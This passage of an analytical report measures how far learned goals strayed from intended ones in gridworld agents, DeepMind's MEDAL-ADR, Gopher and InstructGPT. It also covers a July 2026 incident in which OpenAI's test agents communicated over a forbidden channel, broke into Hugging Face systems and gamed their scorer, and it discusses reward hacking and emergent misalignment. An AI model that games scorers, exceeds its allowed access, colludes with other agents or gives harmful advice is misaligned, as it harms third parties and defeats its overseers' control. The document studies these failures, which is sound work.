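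Unlike in the CoinRun and corner cases, the 25-step agent's training included evidence that could distinguish the learned goal from the intended one. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent ate some apples during training and earned points for them, but never earned a point for picking up a shield. However, an agent that always preferred shields would still have done well in those 25 steps, so training did not eliminate the preference.

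Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them. They place the learned goal in the middle, because the agent's behaviour after the monsters had gone matched neither end. It ate apples but didn't switch to them completely, whereas the 100-step agent very nearly did.

"In the middle" here means somewhere between the ends rather than halfway, since the comparison includes no agent that always prefers shields. The team trained ten agents for each episode length, left out the best and the worst, and averaged the results of the other eight over 100 test episodes each. An intermediate average could come from eight agents that each mildly preferred useless shields, or from a few that strongly preferred them and several that had almost no preference, so it doesn't show how far a learned goal typically strays.

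The outcome loss depends heavily on the baseline, because standing still is a terrible policy in a world full of monsters. Suppose the 200-step agent scores 35 points in an episode, the 25-step agent scores 25, and an agent that never moves scores −165 because the monsters keep hitting it. The loss is

$$L=\frac{35-25}{35-(-165)}=0.05$$

The loss can also be calculated using only the points earned after the last monster has gone. If the two trained agents earn 40 and 30 points in that stage, and an agent that stands still earns 0, the loss is 10/40, or 0.25. These scores are invented, but the two calculations describe the same behaviour. The first includes the agent's success at surviving the monsters, which it learned to do well. The second covers only the part of the episode where its goal was wrong, so it is probably the better measure of how much the wrong goal reduced its score. In both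 cases, the agent still earns points from apples, and the loss stays well below 1.

### Cutting down the last tree

In Tree Gridworld, also by Shah and colleagues, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops on a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. New trees grow more often when more trees are standing. If there are $n$ trees, and $n$ is less than ten, the chance that a new one appears in the next step is

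$$r=\max\left(r_{\min},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

where $r_{\min}$ is a minimum rate, set to one in a million in the main experiment.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 3.5 steps |
| 7 | 0.26 | 3.8 steps |
| 3 | 0.17 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

Overcutting slows regrowth only moderately until the last tree is gone. Trees regrow a third as fast with one tree left as with seven, but about 87,000 times more slowly with none left than with one. If the agent leaves a single tree standing, the grid returns to ten trees in about 49 steps on average. If it chops that tree, it gains 1 point and then waits a million steps, on average, for another tree to appear.

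Unlike the other agents, this one never stopped learning, and nobody reset its environment. Shah and colleagues therefore treat everything it has experienced so far as its training and whatever comes next as the test. To follow its goal over time, they measured its "affinity" for trees at different stages. They ran the current policy for 200 steps on a grid with $n$ trees, where every chopped tree came back at once, and compared its reward $\rho_n$ with the rewards of a random policy and of a greedy one that chops as fast as it can:

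$$a_n=\frac{\rho_n-\rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}}-\rho_n^{\text{random}}}$$

If the random policy chops 5 trees, the greedy policy 45 and the agent 25, the agent's affinity is 20/40, or 0.5. An agent that chops sustainably should have a high affinity when there are many trees and an affinity near 0 when there are few. The measure is approximate because the test places trees at random, whereas the last trees in the actual run tend to be far from the agent, which has already chopped the nearby ones.

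At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Its reward rose as it learned to chop. When reward peaked, the agent still went after trees when only one to three were left, and soon most of the 256 copies of the grid it ran in at once had no trees. Reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent's affinity for trees when one to three were left fell to about zero, and the trees and the reward recovered. By the end, it left the trees alone when there were six or fewer and chopped readily when there were seven or more, and most copies had between six and nine trees. Shah and colleagues saw the same collapse in runs from other random starts.

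Having 256 copies of the grid probably helped the agent recover. When no copy has any trees left, a new tree appears in a given copy only about once in a million steps, but one appears somewhere among the 256 about every 3,900 steps. That gives the agent far more chances to find out what happens when it leaves a young tree standing.

At its peak, the agent's goal was very close in content to the intended one. The designers wanted it to chop trees while leaving enough for them to regrow, and it chopped trees. Until then it had chopped so poorly that any improvement increased its reward, so both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" fitted its experience. During the collapse, however, its outcome loss was about 1 measured against an agent that does nothing. Measured against a random agent, the loss was probably slightly above 1, because a random agent chops a tree now and then and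 never runs out of them.

### Losses that end and losses that don't

The tree agent eventually learned the intended goal, so one could call the collapse an ordinary stage of trial-and-error learning. The agent had never experienced a bare grid before it created one, though a more sophisticated learner might have foreseen the danger. On this view, the agent lacked foresight and didn't have a wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, this view is right only if a little tuning would not have taught the agent at the peak to chop sustainably. The slow recovery doesn't settle that question, because most copies of the grid had no trees to learn from for much of that time.

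The objection has less force if the agent can't recover. When Shah and colleagues set $r_{\min}$ to zero, new trees could no longer grow on a bare grid. The agent again chopped every tree, and it never earned another point. An agent that learns only from its own mistakes would learn from this one too late to recover.

A simple calculation shows how much this changes the loss. Suppose that a run lasts $T$ steps, that the grid is bare for $B$ of them, and that the agent otherwise earns as much as the best policy. Compared with an agent that does nothing, its loss is

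$$L=\frac{B}{T}$$

If the trees come back after a million steps, the loss is 0.1 over a run of 10 million steps and 0.01 over 100 million. If they die out permanently after the first million, the loss is 0.9 over 10 million steps and 0.99 over 100 million. A longer run therefore reduces the loss from a temporary collapse and increases the loss from a permanent one, even though the agent started with the same goal in both cases.

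The experiment with no minimum regrowth is the clearest documented example of a learned goal that was close to the intended goal but had ruinous effects. It also shows a limit to the argument that developers can keep correcting a system as conditions change. The correct reward remained available throughout, but once the trees were gone, the agent could do nothing to earn it.

The total loss depends on a regrowth rule that the researchers chose. If trees grew back at a constant rate however many were standing, chopping as fast as possible would be the best policy, and pursuing the supposedly wrong goal would lose no reward. The key and shield agents, by contrast, neglected chests and apples but didn't destroy them, so either agent could have gone back to earning reward by changing its behaviour.

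### The three agents compared

The tree agent's conceptual distance is about the same as the shield agent's, since both learned goals lack only a condition about when to stop. The key agent's is a little larger. Behavioural distance is small for all three in the conditions they trained on. In the new conditions, it depends on whether one counts episodes or choices. For example, nearly every long episode without monsters probably includes at least one needless shield, but the 25-step agent still went for apples some of the time.

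| Agent | Conceptual distance | Behavioural distance in the new conditions | Outcome loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and Chests | Fairly near: puts keys before chests, but still opens chests | High when keys outnumber chests | About 0.01 for a short detour before the last of three chests; much more if chests stay shut |
| Monster Gridworld, 25-step training | Near: keeps part of its preference for shields when they are useless | High by episode, intermediate by choice | Above 0 but well below 1 |
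| Tree Gridworld, trees can return | Near: doesn't stop when few trees are left | High when one to three trees are left | About 1 during the collapse, falling towards 0 over a long run |
| Tree Gridworld, trees can't return | The same | The same until the trees die out | Approaches 1 over a long run |

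## How far did the partner-following agents stray?

MEDAL-ADR is a DeepMind agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that always went to a wrong sphere, the agent followed that partner too, and scored far worse than an agent that moves at random.

### The spheres and the expert

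In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained the agent in a simulated three-dimensional world with bumpy ground, obstacles and a few large spheres. At the start of each episode, a program picks a random circular order for the spheres without revealing it to the agent. The agent should keep visiting the spheres in that order, in either direction, until the episode ends.

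The agent always earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters. After that, it earns 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, scoring continues as if the agent had just entered its first sphere. An agent that guesses the order of five spheres has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

The agent uses simulated laser rays to detect obstacles, spheres and other players. It has a memory and receives its latest reward as an input. In training it shares the world with an expert, a scripted bot that visits the spheres in the correct order. The expert disappears and reappears at random during the episode, so the agent does best if it remembers the route. The agent earns points only for the spheres it enters itself, not for staying close to the expert.

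A side task also trains the network to predict where the partner is, relative to the agent. This task doesn't reward following, since an agent could predict its partner's position perfectly while walking away from it. But it does make the network keep track of the partner. (The agent's name lists the ingredients of its training: memory, an expert, dropout of the expert, an "attention loss", which is the side task, and automatic domain randomisation, which varies the tasks and gradually makes them harder.)

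### Why following pays in training

An agent that explores alone tends to lose points. Suppose there are five spheres and it picks each next one at random from the other four. After its first sphere or a mistake, two of the four are right, because the order can run either way. After a right sphere, the agent has committed itself to a direction, and only one of the four is right. If $f$ is the long-run share of right choices, then

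$$f=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-f)+\tfrac{1}{4}f,\qquad\text{so } f=0.4$$

The agent is right 40 percent of the time and wrong 60 percent, so it loses an average of 0.2 points per sphere. In Bhoopchand and colleagues' experiments, agents that trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether and scored 0.

When an expert is present, an agent that stays near it enters more right spheres and earns more points, so training strengthens the tendency to follow. The side task was necessary, because agents trained without it ignored the expert and also scored 0. An agent that has learned to follow still earns nothing while the expert is away, so the next improvement is to remember the route and repeat it alone.

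The team tracked this progress with a measure of how much the agent gains from its partner. Let $E$ be the expert's score in an episode. Let $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$ be the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. The measure is

$$CT=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{A_{\text{half}}-A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

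An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, because it matches the expert when the expert is present and earns nothing otherwise. An agent that also remembers the route scores about 1. An agent that does as well without the expert as with it scores 0, however skilled it is.

In a small, flat world with four spheres, the measure rose to 0.75 as the agent learned to follow, then towards 1 as it learned to remember. It then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had learned to find the order by trying spheres and noticing which ones gave a reward. It outscored the expert, which wastes time by going through the centre of each sphere when touching the edge is enough. The journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023), describes imitation as a bridge to this ability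 to experiment. The ability never appeared in agents that had not first learned from an expert.

MEDAL-ADR never reached that last stage because the researchers, who wanted to study imitation, adjusted the tasks to keep the expert useful. When the measure rose above 0.85, the training program made the tasks harder, and when it fell below 0.75, the program made them easier. The program varied the size of the world, the ground, the obstacles, the expert's speed and how often the expert disappeared, but not whether the expert was right. These variations therefore could not separate the learned goal from the intended one, as with the CoinRun levels that always had the coin at the end.

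### The test with an anti-expert

Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent in worlds 32 metres square with obstacles and five spheres. Its partner was one of three scripted bots: the expert, a random bot, or an *anti-expert* that always goes to a wrong next sphere. The partner now stayed for the whole episode. They ran each pairing with 100 random seeds and averaged the scores.

With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert. With the anti-expert, it still navigated the obstacles skilfully, but it followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next and repeatedly lost points. Shah and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing or acts at random in this world usually scores 0 or 1, whereas following the anti-expert gives a heavily negative total. The outcome loss against a random policy is therefore above 1, whatever the exact scores.

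The rules of the game also allow an estimate of how large the loss can get. Suppose that the agent copies its partner exactly and enters $V$ spheres, and that a share $p$ of them are right after the first. The best policy enters $V$ right spheres and scores $V$. The baseline agent blunders into one sphere, enters no others and scores 1. The loss is then

$$L=\frac{V-\left[1+(V-1)(2p-1)\right]}{V-1}=2(1-p)$$

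The number of spheres cancels out, so the loss depends only on how often the partner is right.

| Partner | Share of right spheres | Points per sphere after the first | Outcome loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong half the time | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks spheres at random | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Anti-expert | 0 | −1 | 2 |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and a real agent that sometimes loses its partner would have a less extreme loss. The loss exceeds 1 whenever the partner is wrong more than half the time, so a merely ignorant partner is enough to push it above 1. The expert averaged 23.5 points with five spheres in flat worlds of the same size. A perfect follower of an equally quick anti-expert would score about −21.5 in those worlds.

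The agent's skill makes its score worse here, unlike in CoinRun, where scores can't fall below 0. An agent that often got stuck behind obstacles would reach fewer wrong spheres and lose fewer points.

### Following despite the penalties

The agent receives each lost point as an input on the next step, so it has enough information to tell that something is wrong. According to Shah and colleagues, an agent with the intended goal would follow the anti-expert at first, lose a point at the second sphere, and then start looking for the right order itself.

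With five spheres, the anti-expert's route can reveal the right order. Suppose the right order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The only wrong moves are between spheres that are not neighbours in that order, so an anti-expert that tours all five must go 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 or the reverse. Taking every second sphere on this tour gives 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, which is the right order backwards and earns just as much. An agent that followed the anti-expert for one lap, noticed the four penalties and then switched to this order could finish with about 15 points in the time the expert needs to earn 23.5.

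But training gave the agent little reason to respond to penalties in this way. The expert was always right, so when the agent lost a point while following it, the cause was probably the agent's own mistake, such as touching the wrong sphere on the way. An agent that learned to ignore penalties and keep following the expert had therefore learned the best response for training.

Activity inside the network fits the idea that a partner's presence overrides the penalties. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere, and they suggest that it anticipates reward. The unit responded less strongly when the agent lost a point for entering a sphere, but only if no partner was present. This evidence comes from one unit in one agent, recorded in a few episodes.

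### A goal, a habit or a false belief?

A habit of staying close to another player can't explain everything MEDAL-ADR does. In an empty field, "follow the partner" could describe such a habit instead of a goal, because a simple device that always moves towards the nearest player would do much the same. But MEDAL-ADR also jumps over obstacles, goes round others, and copes with partners of different speeds. When Bhoopchand and colleagues' bot showed a wrong route for half an episode and then disappeared, the agent went on repeating that route by itself.

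The repeated route also means that "imitating a demonstration" describes the learned goal better than "follow the partner" does. Shah and colleagues describe it as imitation in their paper, but their blog post calls it "follow the red agent", after the partner's colour in the videos.

Alternatively, the agent may have the intended goal of visiting the spheres in the right order but falsely believe that its partner always follows that order. Whether the agent has this belief or has the goal of following its partner, it would follow both an expert and an anti-expert. We could tell the two explanations apart if the agent had another way to learn the order and used it when its partner was wrong. The penalties are the only other source of information about the order here, and the agent doesn't use them. If no evidence can change a belief, there is little practical difference between having that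 belief and having a different goal.

MEDAL-ADR's failure may be partly one of skill under Shah and colleagues' definition. The agent can't solve the task without a partner, and if it can't work out the order by experiment, perhaps it follows the anti-expert because it has no alternative. The agent from the small, flat world learned to experiment after learning to imitate, so a little more training might be enough for MEDAL-ADR too, but neither team reports trying it. Without finding the right order, MEDAL-ADR could still have avoided most of the loss if it had stopped entering spheres, which even the agents that trained alone had learned to do.

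### Near the intended goal or far from it?

This was arguably a near miss, because copying a partner that knows the order is the quickest way to visit the spheres correctly. On this reading, a means replaced the end, as keys replaced chests. The researchers also set out to produce imitation. They built the training tasks to keep it worthwhile, then analyzed a version of the agent that scored high on their measure of it. In one test of 1,000 trials, every correct lap the agent completed ran in the direction its partner had shown. By that project's standard, the agent did what its designers wanted, and its mistake was to copy a bad demonstration as readily as a good one.

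The reward supports the other reading. Agents were rewarded only for visiting the correct spheres, and the goal of imitating a partner involves neither spheres nor their order. A key is always useful while a chest remains unopened, but following a partner helps only if the partner visits the spheres in the correct order. Two agents with this same learned goal could therefore get the best possible score or close to the worst, depending on their partners.

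Bhoopchand and colleagues don't know whether the agent remembers a path through the world or the order of the spheres along it. They propose an experiment that would help to decide between these readings, in which the spheres move at the moment the partner disappears. An agent that remembers a path would walk to the old places, while one that remembers the order would go to the spheres in their new places. If the agent remembers the order, its goal is something like "visit the spheres in the order I was shown", which is quite close to the intended goal because only the source of the order is wrong. If it remembers a path, its goal is much further away, like that of the maze agent that goes to the corner where the cheese used to be.

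The behavioural distance is near 0 when the partner is an expert, because both goals then lead the agent to the same spheres. It is close to 1 with an anti-expert, because the two goals then produce the same behaviour only until the first penalty, which gives an agent with the intended goal a reason to leave its partner.

### Is a hostile partner a fair test?

The anti-expert is close to a worst-case partner. A bot must know the correct order as well as the expert does to avoid the right sphere every time, so an agent is unlikely to meet one by accident. Most imperfect partners are clumsy or occasionally mistaken, and the agent coped well with clumsy ones. Bhoopchand and colleagues added random noise to the expert's movements, which the agent had never experienced in training. The agent could still learn and remember the route with up to 30 percent noise, and it could still succeed by following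 when half of the movement was noise.

The anti-expert test shows that MEDAL-ADR copies a partner even when copying loses it points, but it doesn't estimate how much the agent would lose with a typical partner. The table above shows that the loss doesn't depend on the partner being hostile. A partner that had learned an outdated order, or that was visiting the spheres for some other purpose, could cause nearly as large a loss.

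Another of Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests is arguably fairer, because the agent had some reason to trust its partner. A bot led the agent correctly for 900 steps and then began to go wrong, but the agent kept following. Even a sensible agent would have followed for a while after the change, but it would have stopped once the penalties mounted.

### Partners in training

The anti-expert was built deliberately, but nobody intended the agent to follow it. Bhoopchand and colleagues reported this failure as a limitation of their agent, and one of them, Edward Hughes, told Shah's team about it. A comment in the online discussion *More examples of goal misgeneralization* notes that the case "involved no coaxing at all", unlike the gridworlds, which gives it a different weight as evidence.

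The original team finds the result unsurprising, because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. They propose training with a variety of partners, including noisy ones and ones that pursue other objectives, so that an agent might learn when to copy, whom to copy and when to explore alone. This resembles varying the coin's position, which fixed the CoinRun agent. Shah and colleagues endorse the idea, but neither team reports testing it on MEDAL-ADR.

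Varied partners would probably be harder to use than varied coin positions, because the expert made the task learnable. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that agents without one never scored. If too many partners are wrong, following stops earning reward before the agent has learned anything else. If too few are wrong, an agent that always follows loses little, so training does little to correct it. By the formula above, a perfect follower loses only 0.1 on average if its partner is wrong at every sphere in one episode out of twenty.

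## How far did the language-model cases stray?

Language models have strayed from their designers' intentions in ways ranging from harmless to serious. In a 2022 experiment, the model Gopher asked a needless question, which is a fairly clean case of goal misgeneralization. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. This may not be goal misgeneralization, because OpenAI's training had rewarded similar cheating.

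### Gopher and the needless question

Gopher is a 280-billion-parameter model that predicts how a text continues. Shah and colleagues gave it a description of a computer system that evaluates expressions, asking for the value of any unknown variable and giving the answer once it knows them all. They followed this with ten example dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns. For $-3-f+q$, for instance, the computer asked for $f$, then for $q$, then gave the answer. Gopher then had to write the computer's part for a new expression.

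These ten examples were the training, although nobody adjusted Gopher's weights. Every example showed the intended behaviour, so the feedback was correct.

The team then tested expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns, generating 100 random prompts for each number and measuring how likely Gopher was to continue with a question or an answer. Gopher handled one and three unknowns, but it always asked at least one question before answering, even when there were no unknowns (DeepMind, 2022). Given $6+2$, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied "6".

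At least three rules would have fitted the ten examples perfectly. They differ in how many questions Gopher should ask elsewhere.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown (intended) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but at least one question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's behaviour matches the last rule, so it strayed less than it could have while still fitting the examples. Its prompt also began with instructions that covered the case where all the values are known, while the CoinRun agents had no such clue about the coin. The instructions may explain why Gopher handled one and three unknowns so well, but they also make it harder to blame the examples for its needless question.

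It's debatable whether Gopher had a goal here. One commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization* finds it awkward to talk about a language model's goals and attributes the error to faulty pattern-matching. In all ten examples the computer's first reply was a question, so a habit of opening with a question would explain the result. Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude such habits, but Gopher is weaker evidence about goals than an agent that navigates unfamiliar environments.

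The team had guessed that a system which must gather information to do its task might learn to gather information for its own sake, and the Gopher experiment immediately showed this behaviour. They also suspected that a model which summarized news articles might learn to state real-world facts, and would then invent some when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make up facts, but its behaviour looked odd and did not resemble competent pursuit of a wrong goal, so they left this experiment out of the paper.

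Gopher's outcome loss depends on how much a needless question matters. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a needless question costs $c$ points, and no answer is worth 0. If Gopher gets the sum right after asking, its loss on expressions without unknowns is

$$L=\frac{1-(1-c)}{1-0}=c$$

compared with a system that does nothing. For most users $c$ would be small, perhaps 0.1. If expressions with zero, one, two and three unknowns were equally common, the average loss would be a quarter of that.

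### InstructGPT and the harmful question

OpenAI intended InstructGPT to be a helpful, truthful and harmless assistant, and made it by fine-tuning (further training) the language model GPT-3 on human judgements of its answers. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 continued with more questions, including one about getting away with murder, while InstructGPT gave a paragraph of practical advice. Fine-tuning had taught InstructGPT to answer questions, and it did so even when it should have refused.

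Shah and colleagues speculate that the fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, a model with the goal "give an informative answer" would have received about as much reward as one with the goal "give an informative answer unless it would do harm", and the model learned the simpler goal. On this account, the feedback was correct but the model generalized wrongly from it.

Another possible explanation is that the people who rated answers during training favoured detailed answers to harmful questions. By OpenAI's own description, it told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In that case, InstructGPT did what its training rewarded. One InstructGPT author guessed that the ratings of such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not.

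Shah's team proposes to decide whether the model's shoplifting advice is goal misgeneralization by asking whether the raters would have preferred a polite refusal. If they would have, it is goal misgeneralization, and otherwise the feedback was wrong. With noisy ratings, the answer could depend on a narrow majority. If 60 percent of raters would have preferred a refusal, the feedback was right on average, but if only 40 percent would have, it was wrong. The model might give the same advice in both cases, so we can't tell from its behaviour which explanation is correct.

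Whichever it was, the learned goal is close in content to the intended one, because it lacks only the condition about harm. The loss could still be large. Suppose a share $h$ of requests is harmful, a good answer to a harmless request is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0, and answering a harmful request costs $k$. Compared with a model that refuses everything, the loss is

$$L=\frac{hk}{1-h}$$

Suppose one request in a hundred is harmful. If a harmful answer does as much damage as a good answer does good, the loss is about 0.01. If it does a hundred times as much damage, the loss is just over 1, and people would be better off with the model that refuses everything.

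### Cheating on evaluations

A common complaint about more recent, much more capable models is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes this behavior in METR's own tests. METR monitored the models' chain of thought (the reasoning they write out before acting) and found that they cheated even though they knew users did not want them to.

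METR attributes the cheating to misalignment, and the models' awareness makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. But that awareness doesn't show that the training feedback was correct, because a model rewarded for cheating in training could also know that users disapprove.

The best-documented recent case has the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks when agents built on them went beyond their assignments and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The intended goal was to solve the assigned tasks by permitted means. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer, the program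 that decides whether an agent has passed, rather than by stealing answers.

The agents' apparent proxy goal was to satisfy the scorer. METR based this judgement on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so the motive is a reasonable inference rather than something they measured.

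The agents also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents carried on for days after they had found an answer that would have passed. Although the extra work did not raise their scores, it fits the goal of maximizing the score, given what the agents believed about the scorer.

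Misspecification can't be excluded here. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. In one example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package submitted a copy of the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says only that this reinforcement may have contributed to the later behaviour, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. If cheating regularly earned high rewards, a model that learned to "satisfy the scorer" learned what the feedback rewarded rather than misreading it.

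How far behaviour strayed depends heavily on which agents one counts. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 contacted one another through a channel they were not supposed to use, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

| Agents counted | Share that took part |
|---|---|
| All agents in the evaluation | At most about 3.5 percent |
| Agents that had made contact with others | About 58 percent |
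| The 533 agents already in contact well before the attack | More than 90 percent |

The low figure probably understates how many agents had strayed, since some could have cheated without joining the others. The high figure comes from agents that were influencing one another, so they are not 533 independent tests. In OpenAI's later experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the evaluation used the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT, so a model with the same weights can stray much further in one setting than in another.

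Outcome loss is harder to define. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. If a task is impossible, the best permitted policy is to say so and stop, which scores no better than doing nothing. An inactive baseline therefore doesn't work here, as in the flight-booking example. The agents still clearly did worse than inactive ones, because they solved nothing by permitted means and harmed a third party.

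### Communicating without permission

Part of the July incident fits goal misgeneralization better. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams on tasks where communication is permitted and useful. The company believes its agents' unauthorized communication began as a generalization from this training. The intended goal would be "work with other agents when the task allows it", and the learned goal lacks the condition about the task, just as the shield-collecting agent's goal lacked the condition about monsters.

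Even here, the feedback was probably correct only at the start. Severe forms of unauthorized communication became more common during a training run, as one would expect if agents that shared information scored better. The first unauthorized messages may have come from wrong generalization and later ones from a reward that reinforced them, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two influences.

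The agents also resembled MEDAL-ADR, which followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed on. Some dropped their objections when another agent told them to go ahead, while others refused to take part. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. MEDAL-ADR's designers proposed a similar remedy, training with partners that are not always right.

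### A case with correct feedback

Correct feedback is easier to guarantee in a small experiment. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden weakness and then trained it with a correct reward. Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters that is neither a frontier system nor a deployed one.

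The team put a label, A or B, in front of each multiple-choice question and fine-tuned the model to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The training set had 1,500 transcripts, 375 for each combination of character and label. After training, the model imitated each character about half the time.

Reinforcement learning then trained the model on 480 questions, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. Averaged over five runs, accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B. The model now almost always answered as Alice, who refuses questions labelled B. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

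Barzdukas and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which training can't change the characters, only how often each one appears. Let $w_i$ be the weight on character $i$, $r_i$ its average reward in training, and $\bar R$ the average reward of the whole mixture. The weights depend on adjustable numbers $\eta_i$ through $w_i=e^{\eta_i}/\sum_j e^{\eta_j}$, and training by gradient ascent changes these numbers at the rate

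$$\dot\eta_i=w_i\,(r_i-\bar R)$$

A character that earns more than average gains weight, and one that earns less loses it. Bob earns nothing on questions labelled A, so in this case

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_{\text{Alice}}}{w_{\text{Bob}}}=2\,r_{\text{Alice}}\,w_{\text{Alice}}\,w_{\text{Bob}}$$

The right-hand side is positive as long as both characters have some weight, so Alice takes over completely. Her refusals on label B come with her, although no reward ever favoured them.

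The model could still answer the questions. It got 65 percent of them right before this training, so reinforcement learning had roughly restored its old accuracy on label A without teaching it much. In one variant, instead of refusing, the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one, which requires identifying the correct answer. The same pattern appeared in that variant and in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

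The learned goal is "answer correctly if the label is A", which adds one unwanted condition to the intended goal. On label A the behavioural distance is about 0, and on label B it is about 1. The loss on label B is 1 compared with a model that refuses everything. Compared with guessing among four options, which would get 0.25, it is

$$L=\frac{0.63-0}{0.63-0.25}\approx 1.7$$

if 0.63 is the best score this model can reach.

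The same method can produce a model that still fails after repeated correction. The team marked questions with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's performance on those but not on later ones, and after further training on 2026 questions, it still did poorly on 2027 questions.

The reinforcement-learning stage rewarded the model only for being right, which rules out misspecification at that stage. But the researchers planted the bad character themselves, and they don't expect their examples to closely resemble natural failures. The experiment shows that a correct reward can strengthen an unwanted condition that is already present. It doesn't estimate how often ordinary training would produce one.

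### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

The most striking evidence of large divergence comes from fine-tuning on narrow tasks. A model trained on a narrow kind of bad example goes on to misbehave broadly, in areas the examples didn't cover, an effect now called emergent misalignment (Betley et al., 2025). *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists harmful advice, reward hacking and even unpopular aesthetic preferences among the training sets that have this effect.

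In most of these cases the training signal was itself faulty, so they are not clean examples of goal misgeneralization. If every training example shows an assistant giving harmful advice, "be harmful" is a fair summary of the examples. The trained model strays far from what anyone would want in a product, but perhaps not so far from what its training showed. The same applies to models that learn to hack their rewards, since their training wrongly rewarded each successful hack.

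The breadth of the effect still needs explaining, because a model could have fit the training examples by giving bad advice on one subject and staying helpful on every other. Instead it seems to have learned something more general, which supports the claim that a small fault in training can change a system's behaviour widely. The aesthetic preferences come closest to a clean case of goal misgeneralization, since an unpopular taste isn't misconduct. *Self-Modeling Interventions* also cites a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning on benign data can weaken a model's safety training. The feedback in that work may have been faultless, but a model that loses some of its restraint hasn't necessarily acquired a new goal.

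### The language-model cases on the three measures

The feedback was correct in Gopher's case, which did little harm, and in the labelled questions, where the researchers introduced the fault deliberately. We are least sure the feedback was correct in the July incident, which did the most damage.

| Case | Conceptual distance | Behavioural distance | Outcome loss | Was the feedback correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
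| Gopher | Near: asks for each unknown, but always at least one question | About 1 with no unknowns, about 0 otherwise | Small unless needless questions are costly | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Near: lacks the condition about harm | 0 on harmless questions, unmeasured on harmful ones | From almost 0 to above 1, depending on the harm | Disputed |
| OpenAI's agents, satisfying the scorer | Far: the scorer's verdict replaces the task | From a few percent to over 90 percent, depending on the agents counted | Worse than doing nothing | Probably not |
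| OpenAI's agents, communicating | Near: lacks the condition about permission | High among agents that made contact, low overall | Not separable from the rest of the incident | Perhaps at first |
| Questions labelled A and B | Near: adds a condition about the label | About 0 on the trained label, about 1 on the other | 1 on the other label compared with refusing everything | Yes, but with a planted fault |

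## What determined how far each agent strayed?

An agent is unlikely to learn a proxy goal that does badly in training. The maze agent could learn to go to the corner because the cheese was always there during training, so the level designers had limited which wrong goals it could learn. Several teams have since tested what else matters by varying how often the proxy conflicts with the intended goal in training, how prominent the proxy is in what the agent sees, and what the agent learned to pursue beforehand.

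### Variety that separates the goals

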